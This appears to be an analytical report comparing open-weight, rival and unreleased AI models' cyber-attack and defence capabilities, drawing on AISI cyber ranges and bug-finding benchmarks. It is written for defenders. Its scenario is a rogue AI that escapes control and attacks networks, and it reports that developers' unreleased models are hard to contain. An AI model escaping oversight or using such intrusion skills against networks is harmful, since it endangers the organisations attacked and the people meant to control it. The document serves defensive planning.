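The other part of the comparison tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then it stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly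 seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model for cyber tasks even when it was new.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in the same month, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before its weights were due to become public. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

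The assessment doesn't convert these results into a lag in months, which would be hard to do because the lag depends on whether one measures if a model can ever complete the attack or how reliably it does so. Kimi K3 could already complete the attack, as could four released closed models, but it was much less reliable than the best of them. A defender planning for attacks should worry about whether a model can ever succeed, because an attacker can keep trying. Reliability matters more when the defender is choosing a model for its own work.

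On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the flags. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average for the top US models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 attacks, while the top US models completed an average of 20. Much of Kimi K3's partial credit came from stages that an expert would regard as preparation.

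That zero was soon out of date. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had produced complete working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The test shows that by the autumn an open-weight model could finish this kind of job, though it differed from ExploitBench in the browser, the starting information and probably the budget.

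### Is the length of the task what matters?

Results so far suggest that open models come close on short tasks but fall behind on long ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every step right on the first attempt.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

The first two models differ so little on a single step that it would take a large test to tell them apart, but one completes the whole attack nearly three times as often as the other. In a real attack, a failed step is less likely to end the attempt because the model can usually retry it, and the steps vary more in difficulty. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 looks more like the result of a single step it couldn't do than of small chances of failure adding up.

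But errors build up over many steps in closed models as well. If GLM-5.2 had matched the frontier model of four months earlier in every respect, it would have failed on long attacks as often as that model did, and its lag would have been four months on both short and long tasks. Accumulating errors can widen the gap in scores without lengthening the lag, so they can't explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on its long one.

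Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than the best closed models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he is not neutral, but the private test results are consistent with his view. AISI is more cautious. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also considers the longer lag the weaker of its two results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

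Evidence from outside cybersecurity doesn't support a simple rule about task length. Mozilla fitted METR's measurements of software tasks and found that open models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at tasks of around 12 hours, so an open model with that lag would succeed half the time at tasks of about seven hours. That gap is large in hours, but the lag is only slightly longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability.

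Open models also have long lags on some quite short tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed them as about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which is made of short puzzles. Like a 32-step attack, these tests are unlike the work for which developers usually train their models. Unfamiliarity may therefore matter as much as length, and an attack on a strange network is both long and unfamiliar.

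The safest conclusion is that the gap in results between open and frontier models is larger on long tasks than on short ones, and that a defender should plan for this. It is uncertain whether open models are also more months behind on long tasks. The July evidence that they are comes from two models and a handful of ranges, and tests in December 2026 suggested the opposite.

### The position in December 2026

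On October 16, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That looks worse than AISI's result for short tasks, but part of the difference may come from the date to which Barry measured the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the figure as a comparison between today's best open model and the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates GLM-5.3 to August. If Barry measured to October, GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind when it came out, and the rest of the lag built up while no better open model replaced it.

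A stronger open model appeared a week later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. According to Maier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly because it had much more reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

Moonshot also weakened the model on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33%. Part of the model's remaining gap to the frontier therefore comes from the developer's decision. Since hacking skills are dual-use, that decision may also make the model less useful to defenders.

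The most recent evidence on long attacks comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8. The institute built three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network. Its protections include real-time antivirus software on every machine and a ban on weaker login methods, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Both models used the same scaffold and hacking tools. Anthropic's safeguards were off for Mythos 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it to customers.

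Kimi K3.1 Pro broke all the way through Doing Life in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to separate the two models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two with about 3% to 56%. The models could be equal, or either could have a sizeable lead.

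If the two models are equal, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four months behind at launch and about five when its weights became public. GLM-5.2 had trailed by nearly seven months on long attacks. UK AISI concludes only that the gap has "broadly held" since July, which seems right given the small number of runs.

Despite the equal score on these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best models released by December. Neither it nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved on every completed run. A defender relying on Kimi K3.1 Pro in December would therefore have a model about as strong as the June frontier.

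Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer in general ability. Raschka compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new releases on a common scale, and found the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days before Kimi's weights. By December 3 nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

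So on the day its weights came out, the same model was about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in attacking networks. Moonshot's removal of hacking material could explain some of that difference. The two measurements also use different tests and rules, but CAISI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was much closer to the frontier in mathematics and science than in hacking.

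Epoch AI's index is a rough check on the general figure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5.1 on this index, it was eight points behind the frontier in November, the same as the average gap for early 2026. The gap was five points on September 1 by Mozilla's count, but swings of this size are normal between releases.

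Some defenders, such as government agencies and military contractors, may have rules against using Chinese models like Kimi, and for them the lag is longer. The leading American open-weight model in early December was Amazon Ergo, with a score of 323. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights. A ban on Chinese models therefore added about three months to the lag. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached all these scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, every lag in this section understates the distance to the true frontier.

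### Models that fit on an ordinary computer

These lags also apply only if the defender has the machines to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 44 times what a top consumer graphics card holds. A large bank can buy the necessary servers, but a small hospital would have to rent them or use the model through another company's service, and so lose some of the independence that made an open-weight model attractive.

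Smaller models trail the frontier by more. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits each and so fit on a high-end consumer card. In the May 2026 ratings, Epoch AI rated it at 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and o3 from April 2025 (147.3). It was therefore about 10 to 12 months behind, which is consistent with the earlier finding. The rating is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model to fit on a home computer might make it slightly worse.

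With cyber time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a small model 12 months behind the frontier can reliably handle tasks only about one-sixth as long as the frontier model can. For example, it could handle about 20 minutes of expert work when the frontier model can handle two hours. The gap may be even larger, because the one-year lag is for general ability, and larger open models have trailed by more in cybersecurity.

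## Older, rival and unreleased closed models

Instead of an open-weight model, a defender can use a closed model from a competitor of the company that built the frontier model. Such a model usually scores only slightly lower on general tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares models on its Intelligence Index, whose current version combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table lists the top model on six dates in 2026, along with the best model from any other company.

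| Date | First place | Best model from another company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (50) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (49) | 1 |
| June 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4) | GPT-5.5 (60.2) | 1.2 |
| July 17 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | 1 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (53) | GPT-6 Astra (53) | 0 |
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
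| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 1 |

The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and the June scores from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis published the other scores. It changed its tests several times during the year, so scores from different months aren't comparable.

These gaps are probably smaller than usual, because Artificial Analysis tends to publish when a new model has just caught up. Claude Fable 5 took first place on June 9 with a four-point lead, which had shrunk to one point by mid-July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in early September, on the version of the index then in use. A defender using the best rival model should expect to be zero to five points behind, depending on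 the week.

By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62. Gemini 4 Neon came third a day later with 61, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

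The lead changed at least seven times between January and mid-November, about once every six weeks. Usually Anthropic was overtaking its own earlier model. The lead clearly moved between companies three times. Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 in February, according to Provenance Brief's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Claude Opus 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 regained the lead for Anthropic within three weeks. There may have been other changes in the spring.

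A defender needs working access to models from at least two companies, because nobody knows in advance whose model will go rogue. If the rogue AI is a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, the defender can switch to Claude Fable 5.2, which scores at least as high on this index. If it is a copy of Fable 5.2, the best model from another company is GPT-6.2 Astra.

Picking one rival and staying with it is risky. In January, Google's best model was two points behind the leader. Google then released nothing above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months. By September, its last full-size model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 and its best Flash model scored 41, while the leaders scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon drew level with the leaders on September 30, and four weeks later Google was in first place. A defender who had chosen Google as its second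 supplier would have seen the gap grow from two points to at least 12 and then close, all within a year.

Below the top three companies, the gaps are wider. In July, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was six points behind the leader and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was nine behind. Muse Spark 1.3 had narrowed Meta's gap to five points by September.

### Rankings change with the test

On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a version in which private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed, but both fell further behind. Argon went from five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to eight, and Kimi went from three points behind the leader to 12, which put it below Argon instead of above it.

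Six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Argon, eight points behind overall, was the best at automating office processes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, which includes cybersecurity among its eleven fields, but was weak at software engineering. A defender might therefore choose one company's model to repair code and another's to search for intrusions, even without any concern about shared flaws.

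Google's models also guess less often than their rivals. One of the nine tests takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The questions are factual, so the result may not carry over to security alerts. If it does, Argon would be useful for sorting alerts despite its lower overall score, because it would pass doubtful cases to a person more often.

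General scores can also hide large differences in hacking ability. UK AISI gave several models a set of expert-level hacking puzzles in the spring. Gentic news reported the following results in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*.

| Model | Expert puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

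On the 400-point scale, GPT-5.5 was about 23 points ahead of Mythos Preview, its closest rival, and about 142 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were only 3.4 points apart on the general index in June. In this case, a defender would have lost almost no capability by switching to the best model from another company, but a lot by staying one generation behind.

### One generation can decide the outcome

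The gap between generations was much wider on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

The range simulates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate parts, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. A model starts on a connected computer loaded with hacking tools, but has no account on the network. AISI tells it only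 its goal, which is to obtain a scrambled copy of the password of the research network's chief administrator. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes out of 11 would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

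OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. A defender two months out of date would therefore have had a model that always failed at a job the new one always did. The general scores did not show this gap when Astra came out, as the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis put Astra ahead, 53 to 47, only after it changed its tests later in September.

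Short hacking tasks would also have been a poor guide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests the same two models on single skills. Astra averaged 100% on attacking networks and Sol averaged 94%. They scored 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. Sol had most of the separate skills but couldn't combine them on Zero Energy, where a model had to invent techniques and build or repair its own tools.

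Age may not be the only reason for the difference. Astra is in a more expensive class than Sol and cost 2.5 times as much per token at launch. OpenAI also makes newer models in the cheaper class, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which came within two points of GPT-6 Astra on the October index. Testing one of these on Zero Energy would show how much of the improvement came from the newer generation and how much from the more expensive class. A defender who chooses the cheaper class might lose as much capability as one who keeps an old model.

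The conditions of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's setup let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip the outer layer of machines. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The network was small and, unlike most real companies' networks, used no cloud services.

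These conditions matter mainly for whether Astra could break into a real company. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so its success may depend on how good the company's defences are. The conditions explain much less of the gap between the models, since Sol failed on a network that was easier than intended. However, AISI says that larger budgets and better tools could improve results, and Sol might have succeeded with either.

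OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra one level higher for cyber risk than GPT-5.6 Sol, "Critical" rather than "High". It defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The second criterion closely resembles the task AISI set on Zero Energy.

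A defender needs the same skill to test its own network. A defender using GPT-5.6 Sol could have run the test repeatedly, found no way in, and wrongly concluded that the network was safe.

### Who can use which model

Older closed models can disappear quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app about seven weeks after Argon first appeared. Developers often keep an old version running for business customers after removing it from their apps, so a defender may keep access to a replaced model until the developer retires it.

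A model may also change while keeping its name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, versions saved at different points in its development. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier one completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in three of ten runs and the later one in six. Ten runs each are too few to establish that the later checkpoint was better on that range, but it also succeeded in three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. If a developer can update a model without renaming it, a defender's checks on the old version may not apply to the new one.

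The strongest models often reach a small group first. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing their software. Google limited both Argon and Carbon to selected users at launch. When Carbon took first place on the index in October, most defenders couldn't use it, and the best model available to them was still Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also began with a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) described in late June. The wider release followed in July.

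By contrast, anyone could buy access to Gemini 4 Neon from its first day. GPT-6 Astra was off by default for business customers until an administrator enabled it, according to Alex Goryachev. That is a sensible precaution with a Critical-rated model, but until the administrator enables it, the company defends itself with an older model.

Programmes like Glasswing could shrink or remove the capability cost for the organisations they admit. But they give defenders the frontier developer's own model. If that developer's models share a flaw with the rogue AI, the organisations with the best access are also the most exposed. A rival's restricted model would avoid this, provided the rival lets the defender use it.

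A developer can also withdraw a model altogether, and a rogue AI would give it a strong reason to. If a company discovered that copies of its best model had turned against their operators, it might be responsible for the company to switch the model off for all customers. Defenders who relied on that model would then lose it during the attack. A second closed model helps only if its developer keeps it available, so using two models from one company offers little protection. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines would keep working.

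### Models that developers keep to themselves

Comparisons of public models leave out the strongest ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Unreleased models were also behind the Hugging Face break-in in July.

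The sources are anonymous, and employees worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies didn't dispute that the models exist when they replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

An unreleased model is in some ways the most likely to go rogue. Its developer has had less time to study it, may not have finished its safety training, and may run it with fewer restrictions than customers face. It also runs on the developer's own computers, near valuable code and a lot of computing power. Published rankings understate how far a defender is behind such a model.

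Mills doesn't say how many months ahead the unreleased models are, and outsiders can only estimate the minimum lead. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before the public could use it. OpenAI had preliminary test results for GPT-6 Astra while it was still unreleased and couldn't rule out that it was Critical. The interval was longer for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported on it in April, and the public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, about two months later, on June 9. That doesn't include the time Anthropic had the model before AISI's report.

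The interval could get longer. According to Mills, people at both companies and elsewhere are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies kept training these models but stopped releasing them, rivals and open-weight models might appear to catch up in public rankings while every outside defender fell further behind the true frontier.

### Adding up the delays

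The effective lag is how far behind the attacker, in months, a defender's installed model is on the day of an attack. It is the sum of four delays:

effective lag = U + P + V + W

- U is the lead of the attacker's unreleased model over the public frontier.
- P is the published lag, meaning how long before the release of the defender's model a public frontier model had reached the same level.
- V is the time the defender takes to vet and install the model after its release.
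- W is the time from installation to the attack.

V and W add up to the model's age on the day of the attack. If W already covers the whole time since release, adding V counts the vetting time twice. Using Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models as P can cause similar double counting, because that average already includes some of the waiting between releases. P should be the lag on release day, as yaroslavvb measures it.

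In this example, a rogue AI attacks on December 4, 2026. One defender uses Gemini 4 Argon, which it could get on September 30 because it was a selected user. Another runs Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4. Argon matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was about one month old. Kimi was about two months behind in general ability when its weights came out. The release dates and published lags are real. The attacker's two-month lead is assumed from the interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and the month for vetting is a guess.

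| Delay in months | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model's lead (U) | 2 | 2 | Assumed |
| Published lag on release day (P) | 1 | 2 | Measured |
| Vetting and installation (V) | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Time since installation (W) | 1 | 0 | Release dates and V |
| Effective lag | 5 | 5 | |

Argon was closer to the frontier than Kimi at release, but Kimi is five weeks newer, so the two defenders are equally far behind. The published lag accounts for only one month of Argon's five-month lag. The actual figure may have been more than a month, because Argon trailed GPT-6 Astra by seven points on the newer version of the index.

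If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, a five-month lag means the attacker can reliably complete tasks about 2.1 times as long as the defender's model can. When the attacker can do two hours of expert work, the defender's model can do about 57 minutes. This conversion favors Kimi because it assumes the lag in hacking is the same as the lag in general ability. On simulated network attacks, Kimi's published lag was about five months when its weights came out, which makes its effective lag eight months. With that lag, the defender's model could do about 37 minutes of expert work when the attacker can do two hours.

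The attacker's lead is the least certain of the four delays in the sum, so the next table varies it and keeps the other three at their Argon values.

| Attacker's lead over the public frontier | Effective lag | Attacker's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None (a public model) | 3 months | 1.6 |
| 2 months | 5 months | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3.8 |

The two-month gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra decided the outcome on Zero Energy. Even an effective lag of three months could therefore matter a great deal on the hardest tasks.

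However, this calculation applies to a model that attacks just after leaving the laboratory. A rogue AI running on stolen computers might be unable to train a successor, in which case its abilities would stay roughly the same while defenders kept getting better models. If the rogue in the first example had escaped three months before the attack, Argon would be two months behind it instead of five. The defenders would eventually gain the advantage unless the rogue improved itself or stole a newer model.

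A defender controls how often it changes models, though it can do nothing about the attacker's lead and little about the published lag. If it installs the newest suitable model every R months and takes V months to vet each one, the installed model's age ranges from V to V + R months, with an average of V + R/2. With one month of vetting and a new model every six months, the average age is four months and the maximum is seven. Changing models every two months reduces the average to two months and the maximum to three.

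Shorter vetting also reduces the lag, but it gives the defender less time to look for hidden flaws in its second model. Cutting vetting by two weeks makes the installed model two weeks newer at all times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many flaws the defender would have found in those two weeks. If the developers' own researchers can't reliably control their strongest models, an ordinary company's vetting may not find many.

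## Which defensive tasks weaker models do well

Most cybersecurity tests of AI models measure how well the models attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and only one is explicitly about defence. Defenders have to find flaws in their software, confirm they are real and fix them, as well as notice attacks in progress and investigate them afterwards. A model that is five months behind the frontier at attacking a network could be further behind, or closer, on any of these tasks.

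### The AISLE test

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described some of the flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD. The security company AISLE then tested whether much cheaper models could detect the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the results.

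AISLE gave eight models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. It also told them that the function handles data from the network and that the sender controls the data's length. Each model got a single question and no tools. Most of the models were open-weight, and one was a lightweight closed model from Google. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

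The FreeBSD flaw is a common type, in which a program copies data into a space that may be too small for it. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler and depends on how a computer compares very large numbers. Fort graded the models' explanations of the OpenBSD flaw from A to F. Two days after the announcement, he added a test of whether the models could tell that the FreeBSD code had been repaired.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that called the repaired FreeBSD code safe |
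|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | F | 2 of 3 |

Fort concludes that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and useless at another. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole OpenBSD flaw and proposed nearly the same fix OpenBSD adopted. But it failed another of Fort's tests, which used a short piece of safe code that looks dangerous, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed. Many large closed models also failed that test, but Fort first ran it in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

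Critics, including a commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search. It gave the cheap models the faulty function, while Mythos Preview started with whole programs. The OpenBSD question also included a hint to consider the kind of numerical behavior that causes the flaw. Fort acknowledges both points and calls his results an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided scan.

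The results on repaired code are more damaging. Fort ran this test after a reader, Chase Brower, noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the corrected function. Across the six models that had three runs each, 12 of the 18 runs raised false alarms. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable every time, so their yes-or-no answers didn't distinguish flawed code from repaired code. But they mostly explained the original flaw correctly, so they weren't simply guessing.

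Fort replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search and filter out the false alarms. He thinks the scaffold and the expertise behind it matter more than the model. He also argues that a defender can afford to run a cheap model over everything, and that this will find more flaws than running a much better model on only selected parts.

AISLE's business is building this kind of system, so it benefits if customers believe him. It has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, but it used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this record can't show what small models would have found by themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that in AISLE's follow-up, smaller models rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw. It also cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models found neither flaw without hints.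 The hints clearly mattered a great deal, but Semgrep's result also suggests that a defender without access to Mythos Preview would have gained little on these two flaws by paying for the best public model.

### Searching without being told where to look

Niels Provos, the security researcher who introduced the OpenBSD flaw in 1998, ran a more realistic test and described it on the APNIC blog. His scaffold uses one model as a coordinator, which reads a running journal of the investigation but never the program under examination, and decides which specialised agent to send next. The agents form a theory about a flaw and then try to confirm it by running code.

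Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code but didn't prove it was real. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 manually until the model could reliably crash a running copy of the system. This replication has the same weakness as AISLE's test, because Provos knew about the flaw and chose the code.

Provos's later runs are better evidence because they turned up flaws that nobody had reported. When he replaced Claude with the open-weight GLM-5.1 and left the rest of the scaffold unchanged, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. GLM-5.1 used about 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. At Z.ai's prices, that cost roughly as much as Sonnet ($30) and much less than Opus ($150). Provos is withholding the names of the affected programs until their maintainers can respond, so outsiders can't yet check the findings. A smaller model,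 distilled from Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow, so a defender limited to an ordinary workstation may be unable to use this method.

In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder programs, but the right scaffold closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout.

Finding a flaw doesn't show how many others the model missed. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, has measured this for one type of flaw, in which a web application returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The code contains nothing that looks dangerous, so a model has to work out who should have access and notice that a check is missing.

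Semgrep measures precision, the share of a model's reports that are real flaws, and recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds. A defender's miss rate is 100% minus recall. Semgrep ranks the models by a score called F1, which is high only if both measures are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus. Semgrep warned that these results came from one run on one task and that the models used different scaffolds. In August, Semgrep published new results on the same benchmark in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

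| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% | $1.04 |

GLM-5.2's score fell from 39% to 27% between the two reports although the model hadn't changed, so differences of about ten points don't mean much. But Opus 5 found nearly four times as many flaws as GLM-5.2, which is too large a difference to dismiss as noise. In June, a defender could have concluded from this benchmark that using the open model meant no loss of capability, but by August the open model was far behind Opus 5.

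Suppose a program has 100 flaws of this kind. A defender searches it with GLM-5.2 and finds 16, while an attacker searches it with a model like Opus 5 and finds 59. Even if the defender fixes all 16, the attacker knows of at least 43 unfixed flaws. If both sides use the stronger model and it finds the same flaws each time, the defender can fix every flaw the attacker knows about.

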